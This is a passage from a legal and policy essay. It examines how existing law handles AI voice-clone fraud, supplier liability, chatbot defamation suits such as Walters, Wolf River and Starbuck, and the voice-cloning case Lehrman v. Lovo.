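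Police also arrested 27 people over a romance fraud that took HK$360 million, nearly twice what Arup lost. Lo reported in *Hong Kong fraudsters use deepfake tech to swindle love-struck men* that the suspects swapped their own faces for those of attractive women during video calls. They worked from a 4,000-square-foot industrial unit that the police could raid. The arrests may not lead to convictions, but the contrast with Arup suggests that the location of the offenders matters more than the wording of the offence. Fraudsters have since used the fake-executive method to impersonate politicians. In July 2026, Beltran (2026) described in *Southeast Asia’s scammers’ new disguise* a Zoom call with a fake prime minister of Singapore that helped to cost one victim $3.8 million.

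The FBI's complaint centre recorded nearly $21 billion in reported losses from internet crime in 2025. About $893 million of that, or roughly 4 per cent, came from complaints that mentioned AI. The true share is probably higher, since victims who never suspect a clone won't report one. But even if it were five times as high, most of the losses would have come from crimes that an AI-specific fraud law would not cover.

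England had a modern technology-neutral fraud statute long before voice cloning was cheap, but its police rarely used it. An official survey estimated that there were 4.5 million frauds against people in England and Wales in the year to March 2022. In the same year, fewer than 5,000 fraud offences led to a charge or summons, according to the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog. That is more than 900 frauds for each charge or summons. The comparison is crude, because the survey includes attempted frauds and frauds not reported to the police, but it suggests that the problem was too little investigation rather than gaps in the law.

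Prosecutors can often reach the domestic part of a foreign scheme. According to the US Department of Justice, a judge in Brooklyn sent seven people to prison, one of them for 70 months, for helping to launder the proceeds of telephone fraud. The seven had shared the money with partners abroad. Many of the fraud victims were elderly.

### Longer sentences for fraud with AI

The AI Fraud Deterrence Act, a bill that US Representatives Ted Lieu and Neal Dunn introduced in November 2025, would raise the maximum fines for several kinds of fraud when committed with AI. In 2024, Lisa Monaco, then the deputy attorney general, said that federal prosecutors would seek stiffer sentences where AI made a crime significantly more dangerous. She compared this with the longer sentences that criminals get for using a gun.

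Supporters can point out that cloning lets one thief target thousands of people, and that a convincing voice fools even careful people. They can also cite the economics of deterrence, in which a thief weighs the length of a sentence against the chance of serving it. If AI makes offenders harder to catch, the law can compensate with a longer sentence. Such a law would also deter little honest speech, because the First Amendment does not protect fraud.

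By the same arithmetic, a longer sentence may achieve little. A thief with a 1 per cent chance of serving Sanchez's 47 months faces an average of about 14 days in prison for each fraud. Doubling either the sentence or the chance of serving it raises the average to about 28 days. Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of punishment deters people more than its severity. A thief in a country that will not extradite him faces an average of zero days, whatever sentence the statute sets.

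The comparison with guns is also weak. A gun makes almost any robbery more dangerous, whereas a fraudster may use AI only to correct the spelling in an email. More than a billion people use AI as of late 2026, so an aggravating factor that covers any use of it would soon apply to most frauds and would no longer distinguish the worst ones. A narrower factor for realistic AI impersonation would avoid this, but it would treat Sanchez more harshly than a gifted mimic who stole the same sum from the same people. The prosecution would also have to prove that the defendant used AI, which can be difficult if the victim's memory is the only record of the call.

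Federal sentencing guidelines already tie the punishment for fraud largely to the amount lost, and they have long added two levels for "sophisticated means". For a first offender at level 20, those two levels raise the recommended range from 33–41 months to 41–51. A legislature that thinks cloning deserves more punishment could extend the identity-theft penalty to cover convincing invented identities. This would close the gap left by *Flores-Figueroa* without requiring a definition of AI.

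### The FTC and the suppliers of tools

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, can act against businesses without proving a crime. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, even if no one intended to mislead them. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh.

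In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ended the FTC's usual way of getting refunds under Section 5, making them much harder to obtain. Without a specific rule, the FTC must generally win a case before its own administrative judge, survive any appeal, and then sue in federal court and show that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. With a rule, it can sue directly in federal court for refunds and civil penalties, as it explained in the Federal Register (2024).

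The FTC's 2024 impersonation rule provides that shorter route when someone falsely poses as a government body or a business. It would probably cover a clone of Pell giving orders as county treasurer, and Arup's fake finance chief. It does not cover a call that uses a grandson's cloned voice to ask for bail money. That call is still deceptive under Section 5, but the FTC cannot use the rule's shorter route to a remedy.

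On the day it finalised the rule, the FTC proposed extending it to the impersonation of individuals, real or fictitious. The FTC warned that deepfakes threatened to "turbocharge" such fraud, but the proposed wording is technology-neutral and would also apply to a false dating profile with a stolen photograph. The proposal would also make it unlawful to supply goods or services with "knowledge or reason to know" that a customer will use them for unlawful impersonation. Some commenters on an earlier draft had supported supplier liability because foreign scammers rent services from American firms, which American courts can reach. Others objected that the draft had no knowledge requirement and could make an innocent telephone company strictly liable, so the FTC added the requirement.

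In December 2024, the FTC called a hearing on the proposed extension in its *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024). The proposal was still pending when the administration changed a month later, and the law firm Crowell & Moring noted that the new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, could advance or withdraw it.

Ferguson had already made his view of supplier liability clear in the case of Rytr, which sold an AI writing service with a feature that drafted product reviews. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that Rytr had given customers the means to deceive shoppers, and that offering the feature was itself unfair. Rytr settled and accepted a ban on selling any service for generating reviews. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. He argued that under the same theory, the makers of pencils, typewriters and billboards would be liable too.

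The ban lasted about a year before the commission set it aside on 22 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025). The occasion was political, because the White House had told the agency to review past orders that burdened AI innovation, but the legal reasoning in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* is stronger than that suggests. A supplier can be liable for providing deceptive marketing material, for selling an inherently deceptive product, or for knowing or having reason to know that a customer will break the law with it. The complaint alleged that some users had generated hundreds or even thousands of reviews, but it did not allege that anyone had published a false one. Few honest customers need a thousand reviews, so with better evidence the volume might have shown that Rytr had reason to know that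 customers would break the law, but the complaint did not make that connection.

The FTC decision gives companies that sell voice cloning a fairly clear line. A general service with honest uses isn't unlawful just because a thief might subscribe, but a company that keeps serving a customer after credible warnings about fake calls for bail money is at much greater legal risk. However, the commission's majority changed between the ban and its reversal, with no change to Section 5. A broad statute may never become obsolete, but its meaning for an AI company can depend on who enforces it.

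The FTC is still using that statute to investigate AI companies. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, the makers of Claude and ChatGPT, over possible consumer-protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency had requested documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Issuing a subpoena to a company does not accuse it of wrongdoing. If the FTC found that a company had misdescribed its own safeguards, it could bring an ordinary deception case without relying on the supplier theory it abandoned against Rytr.

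### Who bears the loss

When the police cannot find the thief, the loss falls on the victim or on a bank. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), a woman sent £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates after fraudsters had persuaded her that she was helping an investigation. The UK Supreme Court held that a bank must normally carry out its customer's clear instruction and has no general duty to ask whether someone has tricked the customer into giving it.

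Britain changed the result for many consumers in October 2024, when it began requiring payment firms to reimburse people whom fraudsters trick into sending money to another British account, up to £85,000 a claim. The sender's bank and the recipient's bank split the cost equally. A bank can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable. In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 protects consumers when a thief moves their money without authority, but generally not when a thief persuades them to move it themselves.

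The table applies these rules to an invented loss of 100,000 pounds or dollars.

| What the clone does | What the victim can normally recover from a bank |
|---|---|
| Persuades a British consumer to pay a British account | Up to £85,000, less an excess of up to £100 |
| Persuades a British consumer to pay an account abroad | Nothing under the reimbursement rules |
| Persuades an American consumer to send the money | Nothing under the 1978 Act |
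| Fools an American bank's face check, so that the thief can send money from the customer's app | Nearly all of it, if the customer reports the theft promptly |
| Persuades an authorised employee of a large company to pay | Usually nothing |

The first and third victims may have heard the same voice and believed the same story, but the British victim recovers most of the money without having to prove that the voice was synthetic, even if nobody identifies the caller. The rule also gives the recipient's bank a reason to look for accounts that launderers have opened, such as the five that received Arup's money. It covers only consumers, very small businesses and charities, so it does not help Arup.

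Critics of reimbursement worry that customers will take less care if they expect a refund, and that banks will delay legitimate payments to protect themselves. The gross-negligence exception partly addresses the first worry. The second is harder to dismiss, since British banks may now delay a payment for up to 72 hours longer when they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, and some of the payments they delay will be legitimate.

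## Defamation by chatbot: Walters, Wolf River and Starbuck

A chatbot can accuse someone of embezzlement or rape without anyone having intended it, whereas a thief who clones a voice means to deceive. Language models sometimes hallucinate, producing fluent statements with no basis in fact, and some of those statements name real people. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who tracks the resulting lawsuits in Reason's *Large Libel Models*, has counted at least nine in American courts. The plaintiffs rely mainly on ordinary defamation law, which long predates computers.

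### Elements and fault

American defamation law varies by state. In Delaware, as Judge Meghan Adams explained in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), a plaintiff has to show that a defamatory statement referred to them, that it was published to a third party who understood it as defamatory, and that they were injured. One reader other than the plaintiff is enough for publication. The plaintiff must usually also prove that the statement was false and that the defendant was at fault. Most of these points are harder to prove when a model produced the words.

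| What the plaintiff must show | Usual evidence against a newspaper | Difficulty with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| A factual statement that damages reputation | The printed article | The product carries a warning that its answers may be wrong |
| A reference to the plaintiff | The name and the surrounding details | The model may have merged several people or companies |
| Publication to someone else | The print run | An answer may appear once, on one screen, and the company holds the logs |
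| Fault | What the reporter and editor knew and checked | No employee read the sentence before the user did |
| Injury | Readers who shunned the plaintiff | The few known readers may not have believed it |

Negligence in a libel case means failing to take the care that a reasonable publisher would take. A jury can decide whether a reporter should have called the courthouse before printing an accusation. Nobody at an AI company decides whether to check a particular answer before the chatbot gives it, so the jury has to look at how the company built, tested and corrected the system, and there is little agreed practice to measure that against.

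A public figure must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. The Supreme Court created the rule in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), where it looked at the state of mind of the people responsible for the publication. The newspaper's files held articles that contradicted the advertisement it had printed, but the Court did not treat that as knowledge that the advertisement was false. By the same reasoning, a model's training data may contain the truth without anyone at the company knowing that an answer is false.

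### Walters: a reader who did not believe it

In 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group on whose board he sat. After several failed attempts, he got a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host and spokesman for the foundation, was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. ChatGPT had invented the accusation. Riehl was suspicious from the start, partly because his version of ChatGPT had a knowledge cutoff before the lawsuit, and within 90 minutes he knew the accusation was false.

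Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, the court refused to dismiss the case at the outset, without giving reasons. On 19 May 2025, after both sides had exchanged evidence, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial. The post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes her order at length. She gave three grounds, each sufficient on its own.

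The first was that the output had no defamatory meaning. Riehl had seen repeated warnings and knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce "flat-out fictional responses", and a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the output as fact without checking. Cason added that Riehl himself had not believed it.

Walters also failed to prove fault. His lawyer argued that a prudent person would not release a system that "makes up random false statements about others", the ABA Journal reported. Cason thought this amounted to strict liability, because a developer could be liable for any mistaken output no matter how careful it had been. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. Cason also classed him as a public figure and found no actual malice, relying on an OpenAI expert who said the company led the industry in its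 efforts to reduce errors. Walters did not rebut that testimony.

The last ground was damages. Walters conceded that he had suffered no loss, so he could recover neither actual damages nor presumed damages, which courts sometimes award without proof of harm. He could not get punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

The treatment of disclaimers matters most for later cases. In a brief quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), Walters compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who says, "I don't know if this is true or not, but …". Traditional libel law supports him on this point, since a newspaper that labels an accusation a rumour can still be liable for printing it. Volokh has also argued on Reason that a statement can be defamatory even if readers know there is a considerable risk of error. He quoted OpenAI's own published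 warning about GPT-4 that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users learn to trust the models.

The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, saw a benefit in the ruling because it gives AI companies a reason to be open about their products' flaws. But a warning attached to every answer does not help a reader identify which answer is false. Eric Goldman's blog observed that these suits would be pointless if such warnings were enough to defeat liability. The order is easier to defend on a narrower reading, in which the warnings counted because Riehl had good independent reasons to doubt this particular summary.

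The ruling on negligence also has a weakness, because a company as large as OpenAI mostly sets the industry standard against which a court would measure it. A plaintiff with a good expert could argue that the whole industry was careless, but Walters did not make that argument.

### Wolf River: customers who did

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has most of what Walters lacked. In September 2024 its employees found that Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results, falsely described the company as facing a lawsuit from the state's attorney general over "deceptive sales practices". In its complaint, *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025), the company alleged that none of the four sources Google cited supported the claim. Two of them, a press release and a local news report, concerned a real case against other solar firms and lenders and did not mention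 Wolf River.

Google's autocomplete also suggested "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" to people who had typed only the company's name. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, competitors raised the supposed lawsuit with potential customers. Some AI answers included advice to file complaints with the attorney general, and Wolf River said several customers had done so.

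Wolf River listed cancelled deals by date and value. In March 2025 one customer withdrew from a $39,680 purchase and another from a $150,000 contract, and a non-profit organisation dropped projects worth about $174,000. PPC Land put the documented cancellations at $388,000. But Wolf River told Google in March that it had lost $24.7 million in 2024, and in June it estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. The lower figure is more than 280 times the documented cancellations, so most of the claim depends on customers who never signed or never explained why they left.

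*Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), a post on Volokh's legal blog, the Volokh Conspiracy, called the case considerably stronger than some earlier ones because the plaintiff appears not to be a public figure and to have evidence of real losses. The plaintiff would therefore need to prove only negligence. Google's disclaimer was also much weaker than OpenAI's. Users had to click "Show more" to see it, and it read, "Generative AI is experimental. For legal advice, consult a professional."

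Wolf River could also offer the evidence of careless practice that was missing in *Walters*. A simple program can check whether a cited web page contains the name of the company a summary accuses. Two of Google's four sources would have failed that check. The check would not catch subtler errors, but a jury could understand it without deciding how a language model works.

So far the two sides have mostly argued about which court should hear the case. A defendant from another state can move a lawsuit from state to federal court if more than $75,000 is at stake, but must do so within 30 days of learning that the case qualifies. Google received the letter claiming $24.7 million on 14 March 2025 and moved the case 87 days later. On 9 January 2026 Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back to Minnesota's state courts. No reported ruling on Google's liability has followed.

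Google said that once it learned of the problem, it "acted quickly to fix it". But PPC Land reported that a search for "wolf river electric complaint" still produced the false claim on 11 November 2025, eight months after Wolf River sued.

### Starbuck: 22 outputs and a confession

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, had been complaining to Google for much longer. In December 2023 he learned that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was linking him to a white supremacist and would argue for his execution when asked. He posted about it on X, tagging Google's chief executive, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024 she told him she had tried to help but failed, and had resigned. By then Google had merged Bard into Gemini. Starbuck posted again, and on 31 July and 12 August 2025 he wrote to Google's legal department.

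Starbuck sued in Delaware over 22 outputs from Google's AI products, dated between 14 August and 17 October 2025, all after both letters. The outputs included statements that he had been accused of raping a minor, had a criminal conviction for assault, had taken part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021 and had shot a man in the leg. Several accusations involved an ex-wife who does not exist. Google does not contend that any of the accusations is true. Starbuck had already sued Meta over its chatbot, and they settled in August 2025 on terms that made him an adviser to Meta.

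On 24 July 2026 Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case against Google. A motion to dismiss tests only the complaint, and the judge must assume its factual allegations are true. Delaware's standard is unusually generous to plaintiffs because a claim survives if success is possible, while federal courts require the claim to be plausible. That difference explains much of the opinion.

Google objected that Starbuck had not adequately alleged publication because he had not identified who received the outputs. Starbuck pointed to his children and colleagues, to two strangers who had asked him about the claims, and to a statement by Google's AI that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that he was asking the court to believe a chatbot he accused of constant falsehood. Adams answered that it was at least possible that the chatbot was right this time. The user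 count is probably another hallucination, because a chatbot does not normally have access to other users' conversations. Google's logs should provide a more accurate count.

Google also relied on *Walters*. Adams noted that Cason had ruled on evidence, including evidence of the warnings Riehl had seen, but nobody had yet shown what warnings Google's users saw. Delaware law also does not require proof that a reader believed the statement. A plaintiff like Walters would therefore have a somewhat better chance in Delaware, though he would still have to prove fault.

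To show actual malice, Starbuck again quoted the chatbot, which he said had admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Adams called the theory sensational but would not reject it before discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) identifies this theory as the unusual feature of the case. The alleged admission is poor evidence, because a model that generates a false criminal record for Starbuck can just as easily generate a false motive for Google, especially if the user's questions suggest one.

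The two letters to the legal department are much better evidence, because they could show that people at Google knew about the problem and did nothing. But neither side gave the court copies, so Adams did not know which statements the letters identified. She thought they might have covered the same claims and reached people with the power to act. Starbuck will eventually have to prove actual malice in the individuals responsible for the outputs, and a letter that a lawyer received but never read might not be enough.

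On damages, Google wanted the court to apply the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives and where courts do not presume damage to reputation. Adams found that Tennessee accepts emotional distress as an injury and that Starbuck had described his fear of an attack on his family, so his claim survived under either state's law.

She also noted that Google had assumed, for this motion only, that AI output "can be defamatory". She therefore did not rule on that question, and Google can still contest it later.

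### Section 230 and invented accusations

Section 230 was not among the three arguments in Google's motion, nor among those Haynes Boone lists from OpenAI's first motion in *Walters*. Companies with such good lawyers are unlikely to have overlooked a complete defence, so its absence suggests that they think it is weak or do not want to risk an adverse precedent.

Volokh and Bambauer (2026) argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. The statute covers only information provided by someone else, and no website had reported that Minnesota was suing Wolf River. Although the model learned its vocabulary from other people's writing, the accusation lies in how it combined the words.

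The contrary argument starts from search engines. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a federal appeals court applied Section 230 to a Google search preview that had run together text from two neighbouring court cases, so that a man's name appeared beside the words "indecency with a child". Google was immune even though its automatic editing had created the misleading impression. An AI company can argue that its model also rearranges other people's text automatically, at the request of a user who chooses the subject. It can add that small developers could not survive many lawsuits over sentences they never saw.

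That analogy holds for some outputs. If a newspaper's website falsely calls a man a thief and an AI summary accurately repeats the accusation, the newspaper supplied the defamatory content, and a court might well protect the summary. The analogy fails for Wolf River and Starbuck because, on their accounts, no source contained the accusations, whereas every word of the preview in *O'Kroley* came from the page.

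Courts have begun to consider the point in other areas. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) describes *Bouck*, in which a court let claims proceed on the theory that a social media platform's generative tools can make it a creator of unlawful content. The court ruled before considering any evidence, and other courts need not follow its ruling.

### An injunction in Munich

A German court has gone further than any of these American rulings. In 2026 the Munich Regional Court considered AI Overviews that linked two local publishers to scams and subscription traps. *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (Moody, 2026) reports that the court found the AI had confused the publishers with companies that really were dubious, much as Wolf River says happened in Minnesota. The publishers had sent Google a cease-and-desist letter, but Google did not respond adequately.

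The court treated the overviews as Google's own content and issued a temporary injunction. Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the sources, but the sources did not support the overviews' claims. *Google found responsible for AI generated search results* reports that Google faces fines of up to $285,000 if it disobeys and must pay 80 per cent of the costs. According to Security Management, the court also held that AI statements lack the free-speech protection of a person's opinions, because an algorithm produces them. Google said in June that it would appeal, Foo reported in *Google to challenge German ruling* (2026).

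German law does not require proof of fault for an injunction against a false factual claim, so the court did not have to decide what anyone at Google knew. American judges are much more reluctant to restrain speech before a final judgment, which leaves most plaintiffs with a claim for damages that requires proof of fault.

English law might stop a case like Walters's earlier. The Defamation Act 2013 requires serious harm to reputation, and a lawyer writing for Inforrm, a media-law blog, doubted that a claimant could show such harm when the statement's only reader disbelieved it. She also thought it was unclear who would count as the publisher.

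### Notice as the test of fault

The American cases suggest a way to apply the old fault rules to AI without attributing knowledge to a model. Traditionally, a bookseller is liable for a libel in a book only if he knows or has reason to know that it is there. An AI company could be in a similar position until someone tells it that its product is making a specific false claim. If it then fails to take reasonable steps, a private plaintiff can argue that the company was negligent, and a public figure can offer the failure as evidence of knowledge or recklessness. Volokh proposed a rule of this kind, which needs no new statute, in a 2023 article.

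James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, is testing the idea against Google in a federal court in Illinois. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that Judge Thomas Durkin let part of his case proceed in September 2026, although Keene must prove actual malice and federal pleading rules are stricter than Delaware's. Keene alleges that AI Overviews stated in May 2025 that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. He says he complained that month and that Google apologised privately for an unknown error. His amended complaint of 14 October 2026 alleges that an overview still stated in June 2026 that he was serving a life sentence. If Keene can prove that, Google would find it hard to show that it responded reasonably, unless it can explain what fixes it tried and why they failed.

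His other allegations show a problem with the idea. According to Bot Mutiny, an overview was describing him as a "successful drug/gun dealer" by July 2026 and as a former drug "kingpin" by September. A complaint about an invented murder conviction does not give Google notice that a claim about guns is false. A newspaper can correct an article once, but a model generates each answer anew and can replace one falsehood with another. Starbuck's complaints in 2023 concerned a white supremacist, while his lawsuit mostly concerns sexual and violent crimes. A court could treat repeated complaints as notice that a product is unreliable about a particular person. That would help both men, though for a public figure, such notice differs somewhat from knowledge that a particular statement is false.

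A rule based only on notice also provides no remedy for losses that occur before the notice. If Google first heard of Wolf River's problem in March 2025, Wolf River could recover nothing for 2024 under such a rule. Ordinary negligence should therefore remain available for errors that a careful company would have caught without a complaint, such as an accusation whose cited source does not mention the accused.

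Notices can be false as well. A businessman with a real fraud conviction could tell an AI company that the conviction is a hallucination, and the company would have to investigate or give in. The easiest way to give in is to make the chatbot refuse to discuss him, as some chatbots already do with certain names. Requiring complainants to quote the output and give some evidence that it is wrong would reduce the problem. A company that checks reliable records and leaves a true statement alone is not liable for defamation.

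An AI-specific statute could not make companies strictly liable for every hallucination. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court held that states may not impose defamation liability without fault, even when the plaintiff is a private person. A later decision left this in doubt only for speech on purely private matters. A statute also cannot remove the actual malice requirement for public figures. A US legislature therefore could not fully adopt the German approach to fault in claims for damages.

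An AI-specific statute could usefully require companies to provide an address for complaints and answer them by a deadline. It could also treat a complaint sent there as notice to the people who can correct the system, so that a plaintiff like Starbuck would not have to argue about whether the legal department was the right recipient. And it could bar a company from relying on a general disclaimer as a defence once it has received a specific complaint. Judges could develop these rules themselves, but they need decided cases to do so, and Nina Brown, a media-law professor at Syracuse University, told reporters that she expects companies to settle the suits they are likely to lose.

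The most valuable addition would be a duty to preserve the relevant logs after a credible complaint. A person whom a chatbot defames in a private conversation may never find out that the accusation exists or who read it. The logs would let a court count the readers without relying on a chatbot's estimate, and limiting the duty to relevant logs would protect other users' privacy. None of these provisions needs a definition of AI, because a legislature could apply them to anyone who publishes automatically generated statements about real people. They would then cover misleading search previews as well as chatbots.

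## Cloned voices of working actors: Lehrman v. Lovo

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two voice actors in New York, sued Lovo, an AI company in Berkeley, California. They alleged that Lovo had cloned their voices and was letting subscribers make the clones read any script. In July 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of their claims under federal law but let them continue under a New York privacy statute from 1903.

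### Two jobs on Fiverr

Judge J. Paul Oetken's *Opinion and Order* (2025) takes its facts from the actors' complaint, because Lovo had moved to dismiss the case. In October 2019 an anonymous customer on Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelance work, hired Sage to read what he called test scripts for radio advertisements. He told her the recordings would stay inside the company, and paid her $400. The actors say he was Tom Lee, a co-founder of Lovo. In May 2020 another anonymous customer paid Lehrman $1,200 for recordings for "research purposes only" and, at Lehrman's request, guaranteed that nobody would use them for anything else. Lovo's lawyers later identified this customer as a Lovo employee.

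In July 2023 the two actors listened to an episode of a podcast, *Deadline Strike Talk*, and heard a narrator who sounded just like Lehrman. The podcast's producers had used a paid Lovo subscription. Lovo was offering Lehrman's voice under the name "Kyle Snow" and Sage's as "Sally Coleman", and the actors allege that Kyle Snow was the software's default voice. When their lawyer complained, Lovo replied that the voices were unpopular and that it had removed them, but the actors say both remained available. According to Brittain (2024) of Reuters, the actors also alleged in their complaint that Lovo sold celebrity soundalikes under names such as "Barack Yo Mama" and "Mark Zuckerpunch".

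### Trademark and copyright

The Lanham Act, the main federal trademark statute, allows a suit over a name, symbol or "device" that is likely to confuse people about who made or endorsed a product. Oetken accepted that a voice can be such a device, even if its owner is not a celebrity. But a trademark has to identify where a product comes from, and he found that the actors' voices did not do this because they were what the clients were buying. He relied on a 1990 case in which Babe Ruth's daughters failed to stop a baseball calendar that included pictures of him, because the pictures showed what was in the calendar rather than who had made it.

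He also worried about a new voice actor who happens to sound like Sage. The Lanham Act does not require intent, so on the actors' theory Sage could sue the newcomer for speaking in their natural voice. A separate false advertising claim failed largely because Lovo had openly described its voices as clones.

Copyright protects a recording but not the voice in it. The Copyright Act also lets anyone make a new recording that imitates an existing one, however closely, as long as it does not copy the actual sounds. Congress wrote that clause in the 1970s, when imitators were human, but its technology-neutral wording also protected Lovo's clones, which helped the company against the actors.

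Oetken let Sage pursue a narrower copyright claim over Lovo's playing part of her real recording to investors. He dismissed the claim that Lovo had infringed copyright by training its model on the recordings, because the complaint never explained what training was, but he allowed the actors to amend the claim.

The fraud claim failed too, although Lovo's representatives had allegedly lied to get the recordings. Under New York law, breaking a contractual promise is normally only a breach of contract, even if the company never meant to keep the promise.

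### A privacy statute from 1903

In 1902 New York's highest court ruled against Abigail Roberson, a teenager whose portrait a flour company had put on thousands of advertising posters without asking her. The legislature responded the next year with what are now sections 50 and 51 of the Civil Rights Law, which forbid using a living person's name or picture for advertising or trade without written consent. The legislature added voice to the law's protections in 1995.

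In 2021 New York passed section 50-f, which covers a "digital replica" of a dead performer. Lovo's main argument was that this law implied the older sections did not cover digital replicas of the living. Oetken disagreed because the state's highest court had already said that a computer-generated image could count as a "portrait", in a 2018 case that the actress Lindsay Lohan brought over a video-game character. Legislators therefore had no need to mention living people in 2021. He also followed that court's principle that "general terms encompass future developments and technological advancements".

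Lovo lost the argument, but it was reasonable to try, and other companies will probably repeat it elsewhere. Whenever a legislature passes an AI-specific law for one group, a defendant can argue that the general law no longer covers everyone else. A sentence in the AI-specific law preserving existing claims would prevent this.

Whether the suit was filed in time was harder to decide. The statute gives a victim one year from first publication to sue, and Lovo had published much of its material more than a year before the suit. But a new publication restarts the one-year period, and Lovo's software could produce a new clip whenever a subscriber typed a script. Oetken found it plausible that this counted as republication. If other courts agree, the short deadline will matter much less for a clone that is still on sale than for an old photograph.

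The consumer-protection claims survived because the privacy claim did. Lovo had promised its subscribers full commercial rights in the voices. If New York law required the actors' written consent, that promise was false, and a competitor who lost sales because of it could sue. The contract claim also survived, because Lovo had not shown that chat messages from anonymous accounts failed to satisfy New York's rule that some contracts must be in writing.

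The contract claim may be the easiest to prove, since the promises are in the messages. It does not help someone whose voice a company takes from a podcast without contacting them. The privacy statute would protect that person, but only if the company uses the voice for advertising or trade.

### The bankruptcy

The actors filed a new complaint on 31 July 2025, and Lovo again asked Oetken to dismiss the training claim, according to *lerhman v lovo*, a case log by ChatGPT Is Eating the World. He never ruled on it. Lovo's *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026) records that the company filed for liquidation under Chapter 7 of the bankruptcy code on 27 May 2026. Oetken halted the lawsuit the next day.

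Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788. A company whose assets are almost 14 times its liabilities does not usually liquidate, so the liabilities estimate presumably includes little or nothing for the actors' claims. The Miami Herald found the bankruptcy listed as a "no-asset" case, meaning creditors should expect little or nothing, though a trustee can change that label if money turns up.

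Oetken's ruling therefore remains a decision about what the actors could try to prove. No court has found that Lovo did anything unlawful.

The actors could still sue Lovo's customers, who, as Oetken noted, may be liable under the same privacy statute. The statute requires knowledge only for punitive damages, so a podcast producer who believed Lovo's promise might still owe compensation. But the actors would have to find those customers, and few of the claims would be worth a lawyer's time. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that other voice actors filed a proposed class action in May 2026, partly under Illinois's publicity statute, accusing Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia of training voice models on actors' performances without permission.

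### Midler and Waits

Advertisers were imitating voices long before software could clone them. In 1985 Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a car commercial. Her agent refused, so the agency hired one of Midler's former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as she could. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), a federal appeals court held that California law forbids deliberately imitating a professional singer's distinctive and "widely known" voice to sell a product. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000.

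Tom Waits, who refuses to make commercials, won a similar case over a radio advertisement for Doritos. The ad's singer had performed Waits's songs for years and could imitate his growl. In *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992), the same appeals court upheld $375,000 in compensatory damages and $2 million in punitive damages for the misuse of his voice.

The rule in these cases applies to a clone as well as to a backing singer, but it would probably not have helped Lehrman or Sage, because few members of the public could name them, though many have heard their work. New York also has no judge-made right of this kind, so its statute was their only route.

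California had a statute in 1988 that protected a person's "voice", but the court in *Midler* held that it did not apply because the voice in the commercial belonged to the backing singer. Oetken read the same word in New York's law to include a copy. Lovo built its clones from the actors' own recordings, so they are arguably closer to the original than a human impression. But a court that followed *Midler* closely could still say that the actors never spoke the words.

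### The Copyright Office's case for a new right

The US Copyright Office examined these gaps in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1: Digital Replicas* (2024). It concluded that the country urgently needed a federal law because state rights were patchy, as Ball had found, trademark law depended on confusion in the marketplace, and copyright did not protect voices. The Office recommended giving everyone, famous or not, a right against people who knowingly distribute an unauthorised replica of them, whether or not for money.

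Oetken's ruling a year later supports the Office's view of federal law. It is weaker evidence that states need AI-specific statutes, since a general statute from 1903 covered the actors' main complaint. An actor in a state with no such statute, or with one that protects only celebrities, would have had little beyond a contract claim.

### The new statutes compared

Several states had already changed their laws. Tennessee's ELVIS Act extended an older law on names and pictures to cover voices. Illinois amended its publicity statute in 2024 to cover digital replicas. The NO FAKES Act, a bill in Congress, would create a federal right in a person's voice and visual likeness. The table lists these measures alongside New York's section 50-f.

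| Law | What it adds to the general claims | Does it reach toolmakers? | Parody and news |
|---|---|---|---|
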